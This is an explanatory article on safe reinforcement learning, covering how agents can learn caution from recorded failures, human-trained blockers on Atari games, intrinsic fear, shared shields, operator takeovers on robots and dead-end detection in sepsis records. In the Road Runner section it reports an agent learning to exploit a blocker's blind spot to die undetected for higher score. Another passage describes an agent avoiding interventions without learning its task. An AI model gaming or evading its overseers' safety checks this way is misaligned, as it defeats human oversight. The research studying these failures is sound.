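# Learning caution from other agents' irreversible failures

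## Why irreversible harm cannot be learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. This works well in a video game, where the agent can restart after a mistake, but badly in a hospital ward, on a road or in a company's live database, where some mistakes are final. An irreversible failure is an outcome that no later action can repair, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or the deletion of records that have no copy. An agent that learns to avoid such an outcome only by causing it learns after the harm is done. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to teach agents caution from failures that others have already suffered, prevented or recorded.

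People routinely learn to avoid irreversible harm without causing it first. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a beginner learns to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The beginner repeatedly spins up the blades until the helicopter barely leaves the ground, then puts it straight back down, and tries the roll, pitch and rudder controls only at heights from which switching off would still end in a safe landing. Beginners can practise this way without first wrecking a helicopter because they already know what happens to a machine that drops from ten metres, knowledge that a program starting from nothing lacks.

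### States, actions, rewards and costs

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the helicopter's height, speed and tilt. An action is what the agent does next, such as pushing the stick forward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action the agent receives a reward, a number that is negative if it is a penalty. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

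The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters for safety because, with γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps ahead counts for less than one per cent of its undiscounted value. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one.

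The simplest way to bring safety into this scheme is to treat harm as a negative reward, but then enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Each action also carries a cost c, and the designer sets a cap d on the total that the agent may expect to run up:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the popularity of this version down to the fact that the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same machinery can estimate both.

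A cap on average cost usually doesn't forbid harm outright, though. As *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, designers usually set the cap above zero, which allows the agent to incur some cost on average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the cap is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one flight in a hundred complies, ignoring discounting. Some versions, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes, replace the average with a measure of the worst cases, such as the mean cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. This is closer to what people mean by safety, but the agent must then estimate the part of the distribution for which it has the least data.

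### What makes a failure irreversible

Moldovan and Abbeel define reversibility in terms of ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy or, as they put it informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A ski slope that leads into a valley with no lift is not ergodic, and neither is a helicopter, which cannot fly after a crash. Most exploration methods rely on ergodicity as a supposedly harmless technical assumption, but it is false in most physical systems.

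Because almost any machine has some small chance of breaking, Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by a probability rather than a guarantee. They call a policy δ-safe if the agent, recalled at a random moment, could still return to its starting state with probability at least δ. Even deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, which roughly means that no known method stays fast on large problems. They also show that a list of forbidden states or actions would not be enough, because the same action in the same state can belong to a safe policy and to an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how often it comes back.

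An irreversible failure is both permanent and bad, and in practice some person decides what counts as bad. Breaking an egg to cook it is permanent but not bad. Many researchers call an irreversible failure a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

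Three other things are easy to confuse with an irreversible failure, and a learner should treat each of them differently.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian et al., 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next. For example, a helicopter falling fast two metres above the ground has not crashed yet, but no movement of the stick will save it. The decisive mistake may come long before the failure. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) points out that a player who loses a point in the video game Pong often made the critical error hundreds of frames earlier. A learner that attributes a failure to the last action before it will therefore often be wrong.

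Agents ordinarily learn from errors that can be repaired, such as a hard landing that bends a skid and takes some money and an afternoon to fix. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a car learning to drive, which may drive too slowly during training but must never hit a pedestrian, even at the start. Trial and error can correct the slow driving, but it can't teach the car to avoid pedestrians unless the car first hits one.

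In a near miss, the agent comes within a few steps of an irreversible failure but avoids it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) calls states this close to catastrophe "danger states". A near miss can teach the agent about a hazard without the harm, but only if something marks it as a near miss. Reward alone does not, since a flight that clears a power line by a hand's breadth earns as much as one that clears it by ten metres.

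### Why the learner has to fail first

The reason lies in how the agent updates its estimates. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of every Q-value and corrects the one for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The agent learns about a penalty only through r, which it receives after acting.

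If an agent's estimate of the value of a steep dive starts at 0, it stays at 0 until the first crash, whether the designer sets the crash penalty at −1,000 or −1,000,000. The larger penalty only makes the estimate fall further after the crash. The lesson may not last either, since Lipton and colleagues and Saunders and colleagues both found that penalised agents can relapse.

Exploration can increase the risk of irreversible harm. Agents have to try unfamiliar actions to find good ones, and many methods add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely taken. In the R-MAX algorithm, the bonus equals the largest reward available anywhere, so the agent rates a disastrous action highly until it has tried it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) puts the number of catastrophic mistakes a standard agent makes while learning a video game at around a million.

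Saunders and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action "or a similar action". A neural network generalizes between similar states, so experience in one state can lead the agent to treat others like it as dangerous or as safe. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) assumes that an untried state is probably safe if it is near one the agent has visited safely, provided the visited state is far enough from danger. This assumption works when danger increases gradually, but fails when it increases suddenly. The method also gives the agent a running measure related to its distance from failure, so somebody has to know where failure begins.

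Constrained methods also have this problem, because the agent has to learn the costs in the same way as the rewards. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained four constrained methods for 500 million steps on *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to stay below a speed limit, all four finished within the cost cap, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. In two navigation tasks, all four exceeded it noticeably, since the agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe". No method ever exceeded the cap in two other tasks, but even an agent that ignored costs finished within it on those.

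The argument is strongest for agents that learn values directly from experience. An agent that builds a model of its world could in principle work out that an action is fatal without trying it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists avoiding certain substances that no human has ever been exposed to. An agent can also learn from crashes in a simulator, where they do no real harm. Saunders and colleagues object that the most safety-critical tasks involve people, who are very hard to simulate accurately. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually encounter something that wasn't in the laboratory. World models and simulators are both useful, but they have to be accurate about the states the agent must never visit.

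Plaut and colleagues report that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. Without some such assumption, they argue, no guarantee is possible, because an untried action may lead to lasting success or lasting ruin. Work that does allow for ruin has mostly given the agent its caution in advance, for instance by telling it exactly which actions are catastrophic or by giving it a policy already known to be safe.

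### Two calculations

Small risks add up faster than intuition suggests. Let each step carry a risk p of irreversible failure, the same at every step and independent of the others. The chance of surviving n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). With a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 steps:

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

An agent that runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of irreversible failure at each step has about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. For a 99% chance, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million. The training runs of Tomilin and colleagues lasted 500 million steps. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of that length would bring about 50,000 failures, if the agent could carry on after each of them.

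The other calculation runs backwards, from a clean record to the risk behind it. Suppose an agent has completed n independent trials without a failure. How high could the true failure rate still be? Take the rate p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medicine uses it for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this use as a regulatory requirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the studies looked for harm.

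For an agent with 10,000 clean steps, the bound is 3 in 10,000, three times the risk in the first calculation. At that rate, the agent would have about a 5% chance of surviving the next 10,000 steps. The actual risk may be lower, but the record cannot rule out one this high.

Road deaths show how much evidence it takes to establish that a failure is rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that self-driving cars would have to drive millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

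Even this bound is too optimistic for a learning agent. It assumes that every trial uses the same policy under the same conditions, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Strictly speaking, its record without failures comes from earlier versions of that policy.

### What a learner can inherit

The same arithmetic shows why other agents' experience is useful. If a hazard strikes on average once in 10,000 steps, about 37 of every 100 agents that set out to take 10,000 steps will never meet it and so will learn nothing about it from their own experience. The records of the other 63 or so will end in the failure. Pooling all 100 records therefore gives an agent dozens of examples of a failure that its own record would quite likely lack.

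Such evidence comes in several forms.

- Interventions: an overseer stops an action before it takes effect, and the learner gets a list of what the overseer stopped and what the overseer let through. The failure never happens. The data holds a person's judgement that it was about to.
- Records of failures, such as the hospital files that Fatemi and colleagues used. The outcomes are real, but the people who kept the files were treating patients and had no learner in mind.
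- Negative demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of behaviour that someone has marked as something to avoid. The behaviour may come from a real accident, a bad policy or a staged mistake.
- Careful behaviour: recordings of competent people at work. Everitt and colleagues recall a program that learned helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot and ended up flying better than the pilot. Such recordings may contain no failures at all, so the learner sees what careful people do without seeing what they are avoiding. Saunders and colleagues warn that any gap between the person and the copy can result in an unsafe action.
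- Advice on request. A mentor shows, when the agent asks, what the mentor would do in the present state. The agent has to notice that it needs to ask.
- Written accounts, from accident reports and manuals to plain warnings. They are cheap, and they can describe a hazard that no recording contains, but the learner has to connect a sentence to a situation.

A method that learns from other agents' irreversible failures can be judged partly by who bore those failures and how many it needs. Sometimes patients bore them, sometimes simulated robots did, and sometimes nobody did because an overseer stepped in. A method that needs thousands of recorded deaths is no use against a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

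A method may reduce an agent's own failures from ten thousand to ten and still be useless where the agent cannot recover from the first one. The number of failures during training therefore matters as much as the number afterwards, and final scores may not show it, as happened with the simulated humanoid.

The hardest of the three questions to test is whether the learner's caution extends to hazards that were absent from the data, because a trial on situations like the recorded ones cannot answer it. For example, a beginner who has read about every crash caused by wind may still fly into a power line.

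## Atari agents guarded by a model of a human overseer

A person who watches a learning agent can stop a disastrous action before it takes effect, but nobody can watch for the tens of millions of steps that the agent may need. In 2017 Saunders and colleagues had a person watch for about four and a half hours, then trained a classifier on that person's decisions. The classifier, called a blocker, stops the agent's proposed action when it predicts an irreversible failure. In tests on three Atari video games, the blocker prevented every failure in two games and most failures in the third, where an early version broke down.

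### From a person to a blocker

The scheme builds on earlier work by some of the same people. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) placed a person between the agent and its environment. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with lava pits. When it tries to step into a pit, the person blocks the action, leaves the agent where it was and returns a penalty of at least 200. A table stores each blocked state-action pair, and the person can leave once the table holds all of them.

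The person doesn't need to know the task perfectly. Suppose the person's estimate of every Q-value is within β of the true value under the best policy, and the person blocks only actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action is never blocked, because the person can underestimate it by at most β and overestimate any other action by at most β. Any action the person allows is at most 4β worse than the best action, because its estimate is at most 2β below the highest and estimation errors can add at most another 2β to the true gap. If the goal is worth 1 and lava is worth −200, a person whose estimates are off by as much as 40 will still keep the agent out of the lava.

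A table works only if someone can list the states, which rules out games that the agent sees as images. Abel and colleagues therefore proposed training a classifier on the person's decisions. In their test on a simplified version of Pong, a program that checked the paddle's speed stood in for the person.

Saunders and colleagues used two members of their own team as overseers and slowed the games down so that the overseers could keep up. At every step the overseer saw the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. A log recorded each state, the proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained the blocker, a small neural network for images, to predict the overseer's decisions. The blocker then guarded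 the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours of training. In their scheme the blocker stays in place permanently, because an agent may explore at random or forget what it has learned.

Nothing in an Atari game is truly irreversible, so the researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly happens when the pursuing Coyote touches it.

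The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops those above a threshold. The researchers recommend starting with a very low threshold, because a missed catastrophe can't be undone, while a needless block only loses the agent some reward. This stops many safe actions at first, and the researchers then raise the threshold until the agent can learn the game.

A strict threshold can block many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests learned safety filters on scenes with a moving ball. One filter let through 1.1 to 1.3% of the hazards but refused 42 to 44% of the safe actions. The problem is worse when catastrophes are rare. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic and the blocker wrongly stops 1% of the safe ones, it stops about 1,000 safe actions for every catastrophic one.

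When the blocker rejects an action, the agent still has to act. In Pong, the blocker always substituted "up", which leads away from the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and removed only the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the blocker accepted its choice. The blocker never stopped the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had an action available, but in a dead end such a blocker lets the agent continue into the failure. Some later robot systems learn a separate policy for recovering from danger, but these three games did not need one.

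### Two clean records and an exploit

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at that rate an agent that could not restart would still die soon.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs and by one that used a different learning algorithm. It even worked on an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But Pong is an easy case, because whether a move is forbidden depends on little more than the paddle's position and direction.

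Road Runner is harder because dying can raise the agent's score. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the unfamiliar second level. If the agent finds a way to die that the blocker doesn't detect, its score rises, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to die that way again.

The agent learned to exploit an early version of the blocker. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The blocker presumably misjudged this position because it looks unlike the others in the game. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong.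 A blocker's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will prevent deaths if the agent gains from the blocker's mistakes, because the agent can learn to trigger a rare mistake repeatedly.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained this blocker. Retraining it on the corrected labels cut the average death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which suggests that a few human labeling errors had caused many of the deaths.

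Everyone can agree on whether Road Runner has died, but in many practical settings the labels are open to dispute. A blocker trained on disputed labels has no single right answer to learn. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers' agreement on the risk of 125 actions by software agents was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why the penalised agents relapsed

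Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The catastrophe rate of these agents fell but levelled off above zero, even though they ought to have stopped after a few catastrophes. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1, which made so large a penalty impossible.)

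One possible explanation was chance, because the Pong agent draws its actions at random from the probabilities its policy assigns. The other was that continued learning kept changing the policy. To separate the two, the researchers counted how often the guarded Pong agent still attempted a catastrophic action. Each attempt would have caused a catastrophe if the blocker had not stopped it. The table gives the number of attempts per episode.

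| How the agent picks its action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone increased the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions. Switching off learning alone cut the attempts to a quarter, and making both changes eliminated them. While learning was on, the agent's probability of choosing one catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered the game. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data.

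Lipton and colleagues attribute repeated fatal mistakes to the agent's success at avoiding them. A network uses the same weights for every state, so each update for the states an agent visits also shifts its estimates for the states it avoids. As the agent gets better at avoiding danger, dangerous states make up a smaller and smaller share of its training data, and nothing corrects those shifts. Eventually the agent tries the fatal action again and has to relearn to avoid it. An agent with a separate table entry for every state would not have this problem.

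The blocker's training has ended, so it does not forget what it learned, but it also could not learn about the top right-hand corner in Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, which requires more human labour.

### The cost of watching

The time a person spends watching is the product of three numbers:

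C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs for its training, and ρ is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The figure is low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken far longer:

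0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

Training a blocker to keep a paddle out of one strip of the screen takes 110 days of continuous human oversight, or about 330 eight-hour shifts. When the agent is safer, the person has to wait longer for an action to block.

Hazards deep in a task also take a lot of human time to guard against. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge. The researchers estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

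Saunders and colleagues ran into a smaller version of the problem in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked a few shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and seldom went near the other two. Waiting for enough examples at those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen.

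"Trial without Error" suggests that future agents seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to stop them. The overseer could also watch only when the agent nears unfamiliar states, provided that the system for calling the overseer never misses a new hazard.

### Failures that begin many steps earlier

All the catastrophes in these experiments were "locally avoidable", meaning that a last-moment correction could prevent them. This let the researchers act as overseers without being good at the games, since they only had to see that the paddle was about to cross a line. Training a blocker to prevent lost points in Pong would need an overseer skilled enough to spot a losing position early. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which can brake at the last second if it is moving slowly but not if it is moving fast. The overseer of a fast car has to step in while the road still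 looks clear, so the classifier has to learn from images in which nothing seems wrong.

How early a warning has to come is explicit in the method of Lipton and colleagues, who call it intrinsic fear. Their agent learns from its own disasters instead of an overseer's decisions. After each catastrophe it stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. The number of states it marks as dangerous is the fear radius. A second network, the fear model, learns to estimate the probability F(s) that state s will soon lead to catastrophe. Half of its training examples always come from the dangerous store, so they cannot fade from its training data as they do from the agent's. The agent then updates its Q-values towards a lower target:

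r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The number λ sets the weight of the fear penalty. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the agent's average return by at most λε.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hill where the reward grows with height and the player can fall off the top. An ordinary agent soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it started walking off the edge again. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often did not help.

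The fear radius also mattered in balancing a pole on a moving cart. With a radius of 5, some runs lasted for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20. But the agent still had to drop the pole to fill its store of dangerous states, and fear lowers the value of an action without preventing it. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary ones but died about as often.

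Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, use a shield that records the exact state and action in a table whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, then permanently forbids that pair. Agents can share the table, so one agent's mistake protects the others. In a grid world with randomly placed lava, ten agents with a shared table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and they made fewer mistakes as a group.

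But some agent has to fail once for every entry in the table, and each entry covers only the identical situation. The grid had about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, and the researchers hid the lava from the agents to keep them from generalizing from one arrangement to another. The method also assumes that the states are few enough to tell apart, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent is told which action was the mistake. When the fatal action came long before the crash, identifying it is the hardest part of the problem, and the method leaves that to someone else, such as an accident investigator.

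### Lava in unfamiliar places

Unlike a table, a blocker can recognise danger in a place it has never seen. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) measured how far this ability extends in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained agents in simulation on a limited number of levels, then gave them one attempt at each of many new ones. The simplest levels were five-by-five grids with one goal and one lava cell. Even after mastering 1,000 training levels, an ordinary agent still stepped into lava on some new ones.

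Two changes reduced these deaths significantly. One was a blocker trained on the agent's own catastrophes in the simulator, so no person had to watch. The other was an ensemble of nine separately trained networks whose Q-values the agent averaged. In one example, an agent using a single network would have walked into the lava, but averaging the nine steered it away. The blocker had a drawback here too. With more than 100 training levels, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new levels than the ordinary agent, possibly because the blocker stopped too many safe moves.

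However, Kenton and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths when they tried ensembles, without a blocker, in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. They suspect this is because the agent's mistakes take longer to kill it in CoinRun. On the grid, the agent enters the lava one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it cannot change course in the air and lands in the lava several steps after jumping.

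A further experiment tested whether disagreement among the ensemble's five networks could at least signal when an agent needed help. Disagreement improved the prediction of a catastrophe one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less at ten steps ahead or after training on more levels. One step before the lava, a jumping agent is usually already in mid-air, so a warning then is less useful than an earlier one.

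Even the successful grid result covers only part of what an agent would need, because the new levels rearranged the same lava under the same rules. The result does not show that the agent would recognise a different hazard, such as a cliff.

### Learning from takeovers on real machines

Recent robot systems collect the same kind of data as a by-product of supervision. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints while an operator stood by, able to take control by pressing a foot pedal. The system recorded who was in control at every step, and a model learned from these records to predict whether the operator would be in control at the next step. The training then steered the robot away from actions with a high predicted chance of a takeover. Operators usually step in before something goes wrong, so takeovers give an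 earlier warning than failures do.

The researchers then tested the hand with the pedal disabled. It picked up a cube in all 30 attempts and opened a drawer in 19 of 20. A comparable system without the predictive model succeeded in 25 of 30 and 15 of 20. By the end of training on the drawer, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps instead of 11.3%. Each result comes from one operator and one training run. Most of the failures were ones a person can fix, such as a dropped object, and the prediction discourages an action only where a blocker would stop it.

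What such a model learns depends on why people step in. The operator in this experiment followed a fixed rule, to take over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. Operators without such a rule often take over because a robot is making no progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that steps in when progress stalls, which cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. *Q-OIL* (2026) also models the decision to intervene through the robot's progress over time. Using progress as the signal saves labour, but a classifier trained on ordinary takeovers will confuse those prompted by impatience with those prompted by danger.

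An agent may also learn to avoid the overseer's interventions without learning the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a landing task in which one method avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, while another learned to land. Yin and colleagues address a related problem by keeping takeover predictions out of the robot's estimates of future reward, so that an operator's habits do not distort those estimates.

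For agents that work on websites, even predicting when people will intervene is still difficult. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working alongside such an agent and trained language models to predict when they would step in. People did so at about 15% of the steps in the test data. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a model that never predicts an intervention. Its F1 score for interventions, which combines how many it caught with how many of its alarms were correct, was 0.30 out of 1. People mostly stepped in to fix a wrong click, state a preference or get past a difficult menu, and only sometimes to prevent a mistake that they could not undo.

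## Intensive-care records that show which treatments precede death

An overseer can only stop failures that someone foresees. Hospitals have another source of evidence in the files of patients who died, which list each patient's measurements, treatments and outcome. Fatemi and colleagues used files from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, to learn which treatments doctors should avoid.

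Most earlier work of this kind tried to find the best treatment, which requires knowing how the alternatives would have turned out. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) points out that records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received. Warning against a treatment requires less information. If most patients in a similar condition died after a treatment, a doctor has some reason to avoid it, even if nobody knows what would have worked best.

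### Two value functions and a cap

The method sets up two copies of the same decision process, with patients' conditions as states and treatments as actions. The reward is −1 for death in the first copy and +1 for recovery in the second, and all other rewards are 0. Neither copy discounts later rewards. Q_D(s, a) and Q_R(s, a) are the values, in the first and second copies respectively, of giving treatment a in state s, assuming the best possible treatment from then on.

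In the first copy, a course of treatment that ends in death has a return of −1, and one that ends in recovery has a return of 0. The average return is therefore minus the probability of death. The best policy maximizes this average and so minimizes the probability of death. This means −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death achievable after giving treatment a in state s. With discounting, the value would no longer equal a probability, since a factor of 0.9 would give a certain death at the tenth step a value of about −0.39 instead of −1.

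Fatemi and colleagues split this minimum probability of death into three parts:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment takes the patient into a dead end, F_D is the probability that the patient dies at the next step, and M_D is the probability that neither happens but the patient later dies despite the best care.

Their safety rule says that if P_D + F_D is at least λ, a policy may choose the treatment with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment that leads to a dead end 80% of the time should therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time. Nobody can apply the rule directly, because the files do not show when a patient entered a dead end. But M_D cannot be negative, so:

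P_D + F_D ≤ −Q_D, and therefore 1 + Q_D ≤ 1 − (P_D + F_D)

A policy π therefore obeys the rule for every λ if it keeps to the cap π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a). The cap is the patient's best possible chance of survival after the treatment.

If every stay ends in death or recovery, Q_R must equal 1 + Q_D, so in theory the second function adds no information. But both are estimates with errors, and the method raises a flag only when both indicate high risk.

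### A patient with three possible states

Suppose a patient can be critical, stable or in a dead end, and a doctor can give treatment A or B. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| State | Treatment | What happens next | Q_D | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | A or B | Death, sooner or later | −1 | 0 |
| Stable | A | 50% death, 50% recovery | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stable | B | 10% death, 90% recovery | −0.1 | 0.9 |
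| Critical | A | 80% dead end, 20% stable | −0.82 | 0.18 |
| Critical | B | Always stable | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The calculation runs backwards from the outcomes. The best treatment for a stable patient is B, so being stable is worth −0.1. For a critical patient, treatment A is then worth:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.82

The cap on A is 18%, stricter than the 20% the safety rule requires, because one in ten patients who become stable will still die.

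The example also shows why the cap is a poor rule for choosing treatments. B never leads to a dead end, but its cap is 90%, so a policy with only these two treatments would have to give A to at least one critical patient in ten. In a dead end both caps are 0, so no policy can satisfy them. Fatemi and colleagues use the values to warn doctors, not to choose treatments at random under the cap.

Learning what to avoid can also be much easier than learning what is best. A dead end leads only to another dead end or to death, so the learner can work out its value without understanding the rest of medicine. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the cap still works if the values of dead ends are exact and any errors in the other values are, roughly, underestimates. Neural networks tend to overestimate values, which makes the method miss dangers. If the values were stored in a simple table, starting them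 all at −1 would prevent this, but the learner would then treat every treatment missing from the records as fatal.

### What the Boston records showed

The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The data included 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. The treatments were the combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

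One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state by learning to predict the next measurements. Two others estimated Q_D and Q_R. The three networks trained on 75% of the patients, and the results come from a separate 20%, 282 of whom died.

Deaths are rare in such data, since a patient who dies contributes one fatal step and many nonfatal ones. Each training batch therefore combined 62 steps drawn from all the records with 2 drawn from a store of last steps before death. The extra deaths help the networks learn, but also lead them to overestimate the risk of death. If deaths were made five times as frequent, a real 5% risk of dying in the next step would look like about 21%.

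The researchers gave a treatment a red flag if Q_D was at or below −0.25 and Q_R was at or below 0.75. A looser yellow flag used −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's state, they applied the same thresholds to the median value of all 25 treatments. They chose the thresholds to separate patients who died from patients who survived, so a red flag does not show that a patient has reached a dead end, where Q_D would be −1.

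The table gives the percentage of treatments and states with a red flag at different times before the end of the record.

| Hours before the end | Treatments, patients who died | Treatments, survivors | States, patients who died | States, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.3 |

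False alarms were rare, but nearly four in five of the patients who died still had no red flag on their state four hours before death.

Fatemi and colleagues conclude from the 24-hour figure that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The flags alone cannot establish this, because they compare a treatment with a fixed threshold and not with the alternatives. If a patient is so ill that every treatment falls below the threshold, whatever the doctor gives will be flagged. At 24 hours, the share of states flagged was almost as high as the share of treatments flagged, so the patients' condition could explain most of the flagged treatments.

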